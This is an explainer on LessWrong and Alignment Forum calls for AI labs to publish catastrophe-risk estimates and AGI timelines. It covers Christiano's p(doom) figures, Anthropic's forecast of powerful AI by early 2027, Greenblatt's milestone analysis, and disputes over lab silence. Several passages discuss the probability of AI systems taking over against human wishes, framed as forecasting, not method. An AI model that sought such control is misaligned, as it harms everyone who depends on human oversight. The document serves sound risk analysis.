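# Calls on LessWrong for AI labs to publish their estimates of catastrophe risk and their timelines

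## What the labs are asked to publish

Since 2023, writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have asked the companies that train the most capable AI models to say publicly how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and when they expect very powerful AI. Forum users call these companies "labs", and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. LessWrong is a discussion site for people who want to reason better, founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Much of the site is now about AI. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a narrower site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

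Regular users of both sites like to put numbers on their beliefs. They write "70%" instead of "probably", and hope that about seven in ten of their 70% claims come true. Raemon's *Voting results for the 2023 review* (2025), which reports how LessWrong users ranked one year's posts, includes a post introducing a tool for recording predictions and another on calibration training, which is practice at matching confidence to results. A number like 70% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It doesn't have to come from a statistical model, and it often can't if the event has never happened.

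"p(doom)" is a person's probability that AI leads to a catastrophe for humanity. People use the term for different catastrophes and time frames; Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, gave separate figures for several outcomes in a 2023 post. When the term reached a mass audience in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put leading researchers' odds at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. "Timelines" are a person's or company's expectation of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

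### A position on pausing

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on frontier AI development. A week later Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an indefinite moratorium. Within weeks, forum writers who had seen no reply to either from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic asked each lab to work out what it thought about a pause and publish its view, including its uncertainties. They hoped the lab's leadership would sign or endorse the statement and the lab would encourage employees to give their personal views as well. By their count, seven research scientists and engineers at DeepMind had signed the open letter, while probably nobody at Anthropic and no research scientist at OpenAI had.

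They gave three reasons: discourse, coordination and transparency. Labs know the technology, so their participation improves the public debate over slowing down. Coordination is the most concrete reason. One lab might announce that it would support a pause on certain conditions, and another that it would pause if a named rival accepted certain terms. Rivals can accept such offers only if they know about them. Transparency about how a lab reasons about a pause gives outsiders some basis for predicting what it will do and deciding whether to trust it, which matters most when the lab wants support from policymakers or the public.

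A lab could have fully met this request without giving a probability, a date, or even its opinion. The writers accepted that some attempts at coordination might fail if everyone laid out their worldview. In that case, they asked only that the lab say it had decided not to comment for now and hoped to give an update within a stated number of weeks.

### Reasons for building, and for stopping

In October 2023, Peter Barnett's *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* noted that three big labs had said misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could threaten humanity's existence. Their leaders were clear that they did not know how to make AGI safe, yet the labs kept trying to build it. Barnett thought this was a very bad idea but listed considerations that would make it more reasonable. A lab might want to build AGI before a less careful competitor or China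 does, or fear a world in which several powers have such systems at once. It might also believe that researchers need to experiment on large models to align the larger ones that are coming anyway.

Barnett wanted each lab to tell the public and policymakers which of these it relied on, and drafted a template statement. In it, the lab says that it is attempting to build AGI, that this is very dangerous and could cause human extinction, and that it is doing so only because of its specific situation. The lab adds that it wishes it didn't have to, that it believes its building AGI lowers the chance of extinction, and that it would stop in a different situation. The template leaves a blank for the lab to list the "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping.

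Filling in the blank is the most demanding part of the statement. A lab that cites Chinese competition would have to say what news from China would change its mind. The rest of the statement commits a lab to less than it seems to. "This reduces the chance of human extinction" means only that extinction is less likely if the lab builds AGI than if it holds back. A lab could sign it whether it put the chance of extinction from building AGI at 2% or at 50%, as long as it put the chance from holding back higher.

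One commenter asked whether OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* was already such a statement. In it, OpenAI says it builds AGI because the benefits are so great that stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), OpenAI also says in the essay that it will proceed as if the risks were "existential". The commenter conceded that the essay contains nothing about what would make OpenAI stop, and doubted that labs really wish they didn't have to build AGI. That doubt is a fair objection to Barnett's template, because a lab that doesn't regret building AGI couldn't honestly publish the regret the template expresses.

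A related disagreement appeared the same month in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted there. A responsible scaling policy is a company document that says which AI capabilities the company believes it can handle safely and when it would hold back. One speaker would have preferred frank interviews with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who co-founded Anthropic, on why they were building something with a decent chance of killing everyone. The other liked that idea but wanted written policies too, partly because employees can cite them when they object to something internally. They ended up distinguishing a document that predicts what a company will do from one that binds it. Barnett's wording, "strongly consider stopping", is closer to a prediction than a binding commitment. The first speaker suspected that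 companies would commit to very little in a binding document and would leave out what their leaders think about the trade-offs.

### A page of numbers

Another commenter under Barnett's post suggested that, as an easier and earlier step, each lab publish a page on its website giving its views on the risk in figures. The comment included an example for an unnamed lab, with made-up numbers. The example opens with a note that views within the lab vary and that the first figure is the leadership's. The four figures are listed separately below.

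| Invented figure | Event | Whose AI | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI kills over a billion people | anyone's | not stated |
| 3% | AI kills over a billion people | this lab's | within five years |
| 10% | An AI system, mostly on its own, takes over a large part of the world | anyone's | not stated |
| 3% | AI assists terrorism that kills over a billion people | anyone's | not stated |

Each figure is for an event specific enough to argue about, unlike "catastrophe" alone. The commenter wanted labs to link to this page whenever they used that word, or the phrase "AI safety", so that readers would know which problem the lab meant. The second figure is the most specific, and it is the one that concerns the lab's own conduct. Subtracting it from the first doesn't isolate the risk from other developers' AI, because the remaining seven points also include everything that might happen after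 the fifth year.

The third figure is the probability of AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control against human wishes, and it includes takeovers in which nobody dies. If the terrorist attack and the takeover never happen together, the attack accounts for three of the ten percentage points for a billion deaths, which leaves at most seven for takeovers. Since the figure for all takeovers is ten, the imaginary lab must think that at least three in ten takeovers would kill fewer than a billion people, though this is not stated in the specimen. An outsider could question the lab about that, but could not if the lab had published only a single p(doom).

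The sample statement doesn't include timelines. It estimates risk over five years but gives no date for any capability. Readers could infer only a minimum probability, since a lab that sees a 3% chance of its AI killing a billion people within five years must see at least a 3% chance of having an AI capable of that by then. The statement also leaves unclear whether its figures already account for the precautions people will take.

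The commenter wanted each lab's position on record, and would have counted the request as met even if a lab published very optimistic numbers, because people could then highlight a clear disagreement. The commenter worried that such a page might harm a company, and raised the possibility of all the labs publishing at once. Someone else in the thread wanted the labs to publish the data and process behind their estimates as well.

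Zach Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), a numbered list meant mostly for all labs, includes a shorter version of the same request. Item 17 suggests that a lab "maybe" talk about its views on AI progress and risk, and at least describe a worst plausible outcome and how likely it considers that outcome. Item 16 asks labs to encourage staff to discuss their own views with outsiders, provided they keep secrets and make clear that they aren't speaking for the company. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had in a sense already spoken on item 17, since its scaling policy requires it to enforce rules against using the model to generate content that could endanger humanity's survival. Those rules cover customers' conduct and don't include an estimate of how likely the worst outcome is.

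Around the turn of 2025, LessWrong users voted on the posts of 2023 in a retrospective review, and Barnett's ranked 37th of 214. One reviewer called it "still good" and thought that a responsible developer should not pause alone but should discuss its "crazy situation", the costs and benefits of its options, what it would do under different circumstances, and its views on the risks. The reviewer added that no lab had done this and that Anthropic's "Core Views" did not count.

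Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published seven months before Barnett's post, was the obvious candidate. It says the company expects AI to have a very large impact, "possibly in the coming decade", and considers its picture of rapid progress more likely than not. This is an institutional estimate, one a company publishes as its own, though it is loose. Anthropic justifies building the most capable models by arguing that some safety research requires them. It describes three risk scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a serious effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic explains what it would do in each, which is part of what the reviewer wanted, but gives no probabilities. Barnett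 had asked for specific observations, whereas Anthropic warns that signs of the pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. In the forum thread *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a reader worried about racing towards that scenario had to argue from an assumed likelihood of "33%ish". The reviewer's verdict seems right about the numbers and the conditions for stopping, but a little harsh on the rest.

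### Evidence and staff views

Later proposals ask labs to publish material that someone could use to form an estimate. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* describes a document that gathers the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk at one company. It would cover how well the company had followed its safety commitments and what had gone wrong, including security breaches and cases of AI models misbehaving. It would also identify any dangers that the evidence was too weak to rule out, and include interviews with relevant employees about the risks and about the capabilities they expect next.

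Under the proposal, a report need not make any specific claim about the level of risk, as long as it includes all the significant non-public information someone would need to estimate it. Outside experts without financial ties to AI companies would check what the company had redacted and comment on the level of risk themselves. The web page's "AI kills over a billion people" covers every developer and, with no date given, the whole future, while a risk report covers one company over a short period. A lab could publish an excellent report without revealing its leaders' p(doom). If it published only that number, outsiders would learn what the leaders believe but not why.

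A safety case, the alternative in the title, is a structured argument that a system is safe. The post warns that staff who have to write one will start arguing like advocates, especially at a company that would carry on even if the argument failed. It also raises a good objection to its own position, which is that developers ought to bear the burden of proof, and that when evidence is scarce, "nobody has shown this is dangerous" sounds like permission to continue. It replies that the burden does lie with developers, but that insisting on safety cases will in practice produce bad ones, which probably won't move anybody to strong action. That reply is a political forecast, and the post offers little evidence for it.

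The proposal is weaker on timing. Full reports might begin only when AI speeds up algorithmic progress by about 50% or could do an entry-level technical job, though trial runs would start immediately. One commenter asked how anyone would measure algorithmic progress, and expected that labs could use the vagueness to delay the reports for a long time.

Requests for dates are rare. Stein-Perlman's "views on AI progress" and the staff interviews come closest. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) does not ask labs for timelines or probabilities, though its writer sees a good chance of AGI before the decade is out and expects the company that gets there to keep quiet about it for months. The post asks chief executives to promise not to develop AGI secretly. Once models pass certain test scores, companies would publish their best internal results, give at least ten thousand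 outside researchers access to the models they use in-house, and keep a public safety case up to date, which employees could criticise online without getting approval first. These measures concern what AI can already do. The writer guesses that the public typically hears of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, so the disclosures would give outsiders more current information for their own forecasts.

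## What a published probability or date tells outsiders

Earlier in 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had published a post with real figures much like the invented ones on the proposed web page, though he spoke only for himself. He wrote it largely to clear up confusion after some people misread a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

### Christiano's figures

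*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects Christiano's estimates and readers' diagrams of them. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for those systems not taking over but building smarter ones that eventually do. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9. His largest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. This adds 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for other failures during a period of rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

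The 11 points for deadly takeovers are included in both the 22 and the 20, so adding those two totals would count deadly takeovers twice. Subtracting 20 from 46 leaves 26 points, more than half of what Christiano might call doom, for futures that humanity ruins while most people survive the first ten years.

Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that kills most people, so someone who wants to know how deadly he thinks a takeover would be will probably divide 11 by 22 and get 50%. A commenter who had charted the figures noticed that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no time limit. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people later, the ratio would be 14 to 22, or 64%. When another reader asked about the time limits, Christiano replied that almost all his takeover probability fell within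 the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. That makes 50% roughly right, although a takeover late in the ten years could still kill people after the period ends.

He was also imprecise about death. By "most humans" he meant more than half, but when he added up the 46%, he treated mass death without takeover as roughly the same as extinction. He said he thought that was close to true but wasn't sure exactly what his view was.

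All of these estimates are all-things-considered, so they already allow for people doing their best to prevent the outcome. In the comments, Christiano also guessed at a conditional estimate: perhaps a 50% chance of takeover if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it, against 22% with realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% was more comparable to his all-things-considered estimate of 15% for systems built by humans. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he would go up to 80 or 90%. He doubted that "no effort" was fully coherent, partly because it is hard to separate government policy from what firms do voluntarily. Someone who saw "15%" and "50%" in different places could easily conclude that he had changed his mind.

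The exchange began with a commenter whose own conditional estimate was above 95%. Christiano thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement about how hard the problem is. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people tried had proved insufficient. That assumption nearly guarantees a high estimate. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether people will do enough, and the commenter didn't want to put a firm number on that.

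Christiano told readers not to rely too heavily on his numbers. They were best guesses meant to communicate his beliefs, not outputs of a calibrated model, and he asked people to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. One reader suggested that he publish his average and usual range instead of a single day's estimate. It seems sensible to ask labs to do the same.

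Even numbers this rough corrected two readers' mistaken impressions of what Christiano believed, though both had followed his work closely enough to comment on it. One, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was nearer 20% than 50% and learned that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed. In another thread, Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at about 20%, and a reader said they would have guessed anything from 30 to 90%.

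Separate figures also allow comparisons that a single figure would not. A later commenter took two estimates from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who put doom at 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. These imply at least a 75% chance that doom, if it happens, means extinction by 2050. For Christiano, the commenter divided 20 by 46 to get a maximum of 43%, but guessed that the true figure was below 30%, since most humans could die without humanity going extinct and powerful AI might arrive too late to cause extinction by 2050. Buterin is far more optimistic than Christiano overall but expects a much larger share of bad outcomes to involve extinction by that date.

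People can still conflate figures that were published separately. A tweet gave Christiano's p(doom) as 50% and described it as the probability of AI killing everyone. He thought the 50% was his figure for humanity messing up its future, so "killing everyone" was the wrong description. He also said he generally didn't know what people meant by p(doom).

### Objections to the number

Some forum users credit Yudkowsky with the idea of p(doom), but he wants people to stop exchanging these estimates. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his argument that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, and that most lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful. He thinks a p(doom) figure works socially like an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, refused to give an interviewer a figure because he wasn't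 confident in any answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter.

A commenter under Christiano's post offered some evidence for this view after writing down a set of credences and finding many of them close to Christiano's. The commenter guessed that the match mostly reflected how uninformative explicit credences are in this area. In a separate discussion, someone asked why so many people settle on 5% and hardly anyone on 0.1%, and suspected that 5% means "can't rule it out". If that is right, two people who both say 5% may not agree on anything. A participant in the p(doom) thread compared them to two strangers who each average a list of numbers, both report "seven", and assume they agree, though their lists may have nothing in common.

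The main reply in that thread was that numbers are clearer than words and that people can check them against each other. The comparison with Buterin and the argument over 11 and 22 are good examples, since neither would have been possible with phrases like "fairly likely". But both needed several figures from the same person, which suggests that most of the criticism applies to a lone p(doom) and much less of it to a table of estimates. The same defender of numbers suggested adding scenarios, which would show some of the reasoning that the averages hide. The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's complaint recommends that people who can't honestly be more precise give a range rather than a word like "probably", which means different things to different people.

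The word "doom" is also ambiguous. One commenter's biggest complaint was that it could mean AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by takeover, or the loss of all value in the future, which have pretty different probabilities. Another had seen people give a p(doom) of 45% alongside 20% for extinction and 50% for takeover, and a casual listener would mistake the 45% for the chance that everyone dies.

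A risk estimate is easy to make clearer by naming the event it refers to. One participant called "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question and thought it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving a bottom line. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen counts "p(doom) from AI takeover" and timelines among the concepts that are good enough to be very useful despite important edge cases.

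Yudkowsky also wants the probability to be conditional on what people do, and suggests asking instead for the minimum policy that would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters pointed out that it isn't clear whose policy he means or how low the risk must fall before a policy counts as preventing extinction, and that several measures might work together when none would be enough alone. Another forum writer defended the unconditional question by comparing it to asking whether a country is likely to win a war, which is worth asking even though the answer depends heavily on what people choose to do.

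As a compromise, a lab could give one figure for the risk if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and another for the risk all things considered. That separates how hard the problem is from how well people will handle it. The objection is that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger, and someone will end up quoting it as a forecast. Christiano's 50% could be misquoted in the same way. A lab that published both figures would have to state the condition every time it gave the conditional one.

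The last worry is about how readers use the number. One person with an estimate near 5% described deferring "at a discount" to experts with much higher figures, and noted that this probably rewards the experts for exaggerating. If readers halve every estimate, someone who believes 30% and wants readers to believe it too has a reason to say 60%. Someone else replied that this incentive could exist but that they didn't see it having an effect. Neither offered data. Others defended limited deference, saying that people who won't study the arguments might reasonably follow a vague consensus of people they trust. A lab's number would attract more deference than a forum user's, and a lab has commercial reasons to skew it, so the evidence behind it would matter more.

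### Anthropic's date

A defender of the takeover question thought timelines were even more important, because people's decisions depend on them more directly. By late 2025, Anthropic had published an official AGI timeline. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined it that November in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and knew of no other AI company that had published one.

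Even an institutional estimate can leave outsiders unsure how confident the institution is and how many of its staff agree. In March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House's science and technology office. In its blog post about them, the company wrote that it expects powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", though also that powerful AI will be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. The blog post cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt thought these statements could mean anything from about a 25% chance by early 2027 to more than 50%, and assumed 50%. He knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines that short except Amodei and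 another co-founder, Jack Clark.

Anthropic was more specific about the capability. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use a computer as a remote worker does, and independently carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt took this to mean that AI could automate AI research and development (R&D) more or less completely, nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

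Greenblatt put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%, mainly because it needed progress far above the existing trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a human, for a model to complete it half the time. Greenblatt's extrapolation gave 16 hours by the end of 2026, which is a long way from replacing research engineers. He also expected the last few missing skills to take a while, and thought that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only around 70%. He had some sympathy for the opposite view, that AI had gone from almost no independent software engineering to being fairly good at it in 18 months and might make the remaining progress as quickly.

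Greenblatt worked out what should happen before July 2027 if Anthropic was right, because waiting until then to find out would be a poor way to prepare for powerful AI. Anthropic had published almost no milestones, so he made his own by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research, to about 60% of its length.

| Month | What Greenblatt thought Anthropic's date required |
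|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work as if 1.8 times faster; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times faster; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times faster; AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI automates research engineering fully or nearly so |
| February 2027 | AI does the same for all AI R&D |
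| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row.

### The forecast in late 2026

In 2026, AI progressed much faster than he expected on software tasks that are easy to check. In the spring he reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) that AI had done what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large projects, largely by itself. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind about four times as long as those it could manage on METR's tests, and now thought they were around 20 times as long. He called this a clear error in his earlier predictions and raised his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit under 30%. The AI's judgment was still quite bad in many areas and was improving more slowly.

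The speed-up of engineers is harder to interpret. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated an average fourfold speed-up in coding, which would put the company ahead of the June milestone. Greenblatt's private estimate was a 1.7-fold speed-up, but it covered all AI R&D labour, where he would expect a smaller gain than in coding. The update's forecasters suspected that the employees' estimates were too high.

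By November there was outside evidence about overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Taken at face value, the central figures mean that AI made progress about 80% faster. By Greenblatt's earlier reckoning, engineers working ten times faster would speed up progress by less than that. But AI may have helped with more than engineering, and the range is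 too wide to put much weight on the comparison.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts this pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Progress would have to be roughly that far ahead to meet Anthropic's date, because powerful AI arrives about six months earlier in Greenblatt's reconstruction than in *AI 2027*.

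Models are still weak at work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing and designing experiments is a large part of AI R&D, so these results make it less likely that full automation of research would follow two months after the December milestone, full automation of research engineering. On the evidence so far, Greenblatt underestimated the pace of progress in 2026, and Anthropic's date still looks more likely than not to be wrong.

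Greenblatt had written beforehand that if the June milestones were roughly met, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. The case for that update is stronger for someone who trusts the employee survey than for someone who trusts his figure of 1.7. Two such people disagree about a measurement, which is a narrower and more useful dispute than whether AGI is near.

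### Scoring a date and scoring doom

Outsiders can check a dated forecast once the date passes. If AI still can't do any of the jobs on Greenblatt's list by July 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have failed. People on both sides will be around to argue about the result, and they may disagree about marginal cases, especially if a lab keeps its best system private. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

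How much the outcome shows depends on the probability each side assigned, and Anthropic never gave one. Suppose Anthropic meant 50%, while Greenblatt said 6%. If powerful AI arrives by the predicted date, Anthropic will have given that outcome about eight times the probability he did, which would be strong evidence for its view of AI progress. If it doesn't, he will have given that outcome 94% and Anthropic 50%, a ratio of less than two, so the evidence for his view would be weaker. Greenblatt accepted that a miss alone shouldn't change people's views too much, but he wanted Anthropic to admit the miss and update.

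An extinction probability is hard to check against the outcome. If extinction happens, nobody is left to compare forecasts, and survival is only weak evidence for one forecast over another. Christiano put the probability that most humans die at 20%, which gives survival 80%. Someone who said 2% would have given survival 98%, only about 1.2 times as much. Survival might also mean that the warnings worked, since his figure already assumed some precautions. And there is only one trial, so nobody can check whether his 20% forecasts of this kind come true one time in five.

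Some of his other figures are a little easier to check, since people could survive an AI takeover and know that it had happened. But whether humanity had "irreversibly" damaged its future might stay in dispute for centuries. The practical test for any of these is to ask what the forecaster expects to see earlier and check that, as Greenblatt did with Anthropic. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true, though with complications. He also thought the share of code was a poor measure, because AI probably already wrote most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed, yet they reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

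## Whether silence is evasive

A lab could have respectable reasons for keeping its risk estimates and timelines private, but many LessWrong users suspect worse ones. People misquote such numbers, and nobody can easily score them for accuracy.

### The charge

A commenter under *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* accepted that, in extreme cases, something might be worth risking the Earth for. But the commenter called it "indefensible" for a lab to take that risk unilaterally without telling everyone else what it is and how large it is. This objection holds even if the lab is right to go ahead, because it assumes that people exposed to a danger are entitled to know about it. Saunders (2024), who had spent three years at OpenAI, went further in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He argued that when an organisation's technology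 imposes significant risks on everyone, the public and the scientific community must help decide how to reduce them.

This argument supports publishing evidence at least as strongly as publishing a p(doom). If a lab released its test results and incident records but kept its leaders' guesses private, outsiders would know much of what the lab knows about the danger, but they still couldn't tell whether the leaders believed what they said in public.

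Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs only as Gabe published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in October 2023. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately think all progress towards AGI should stop, and that otherwise there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies, but say something milder in public. Leahy and Gabe count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the motive. Their main example was public praise for responsible scaling policies from people who would rather have stopped all progress towards AGI. Leahy and Gabe then kept hearing that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue.

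They also accused Christiano of the "loudest silence". He had already published his estimates by then, so their complaint was that he hadn't called for a stop. People arguing about silence often confuse publishing an estimate with calling for a halt. Someone can disclose a high p(doom) and still oppose a halt, or support one because even a low p(doom) seems too high.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, gave an example that does concern the risk itself. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as having called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, objected that jobs weren't Altman's worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm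 to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission and thought anyone who runs a lab and has a p(doom) of even 10% should report it in full when elected representatives ask.

Other commenters disputed the word "lying". One said that hiding a belief may be misleading, but most people wouldn't call it a lie. The commenter added that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere. By the same reasoning, someone who wants a pause can honestly promote scaling policies. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the co-authors, complained about critics who said that lies of omission are not lies. One critic had argued that courts wouldn't need witnesses to swear to tell "the whole truth" if leaving something out already counted as lying.

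*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a forum dialogue, takes a middle position that seems about right. One participant agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were misplaced, and had become more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington. The minimum-wage example also suggests judging people by whether they answer truthfully when asked. The campaigner is honest because anyone who asks will hear "$20". Altman's answer is harder to defend than most of the silences Leahy and Gabe complained about, because he was responding to a senator's question.

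It is also hard to check Leahy and Gabe's claim that many leaders of AGI companies privately say progress should stop in a saner world. A commenter under Barnett's post had heard something similar about the heads of the labs, but from a talk by Leahy, so the two reports aren't independent. Someone else asked whether most people on labs' safety teams believed the statement that Leahy and Gabe wanted them to make, and worried that readers would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

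### Replies from inside the labs

In September 2025, two LessWrong writers directed the charge of evasiveness at individual lab employees. They argued that employees who had joined a lab to make it safer, thought the race between labs unacceptably dangerous, and would prefer a ban on AGI should say so publicly. Those with influence should also press the lab to let employees say this without retaliation, and announce publicly if they failed. The writers wanted everyone else to praise employees who speak out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't.

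Their main reason was coordination. An international agreement becomes possible only when people know that others would support it, and an employee who privately wants one but never says so makes it look less popular than it is. Employees could stay in their jobs and keep working on the race as a second-best plan, provided they said they would prefer an agreement.

Several lab employees replied, and they disagreed about the premise. One at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. An OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity but, allowing for humanity's response, called the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". That employee opposed a ban on AI or AGI, but not a pre-emptive ban on dangerous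 superintelligence. If both had stayed silent, an outsider who assumed they secretly wanted a ban would have been right about one of them.

Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who had refused to give an interviewer a p(doom), gave the fullest defence of silence. He doubted that a ban was politically achievable or that governments would implement one well, and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every other plan would fail. He also expected public statements either to go unnoticed or to do harm within the lab, where senior figures might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listen to them less.

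In Nanda's view, communications staff at a large company let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if the staff trust them not to produce an alarming headline, and often require the right to edit the recording. He said an employee who causes trouble probably won't get permission next time. He thought a lab would be unlikely to fire anyone for expressing these beliefs, but might fire someone who kept giving interviews after being told to stop. He advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He conceded that people who watched his own recent podcast interview might draw wrong conclusions from it, but considered that downside acceptable.

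Nate Soares, who had recently co-written a book arguing for a halt, replied that labs use alignment research as a reason to continue their work, so a researcher who cheerfully explains that research without mentioning that they think the whole situation is crazy helps to reassure people. Several elected officials had told him they noticed when people at labs warned of risk but never asked anyone to stop them. He thought a statement from even twelve respected people inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, made such a statement, and recommended internal memos instead.

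They disagreed partly about how risky it is to speak out, and the evidence is anecdotal. The Anthropic employee regularly expressed these views at work without social repercussions, but wouldn't assume the same of other labs. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI. In hindsight, there had often been nothing specific to fear. If that experience is common, some employees stay silent out of vague fear rather than as a considered strategy or to deceive, and a lab could easily reduce this silence by telling staff what they are free to say.

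The proposed scepticism towards silent employees could also distort what people say and make their estimates less informative, since some might give them only to avoid suspicion. One commenter expected that once a public stance became the norm, peer pressure would push people into statements more extreme than their real views.

### Silence under contract

In 2024 it emerged that some former OpenAI employees had signed away their right to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison (2024) quotes, had seen an agreement that forbade them to do so for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

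*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from that May, found that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. It noted that outsiders could easily take their silence to mean they had no significant criticisms. The post originally said one clause prohibited anything that might harm OpenAI's business. After Jacob Hilton argued that the clause was only meant to stop people stealing the company's business relationships, a note was added to the post saying he might be right.

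OpenAI apologised within days of Piper's report and released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

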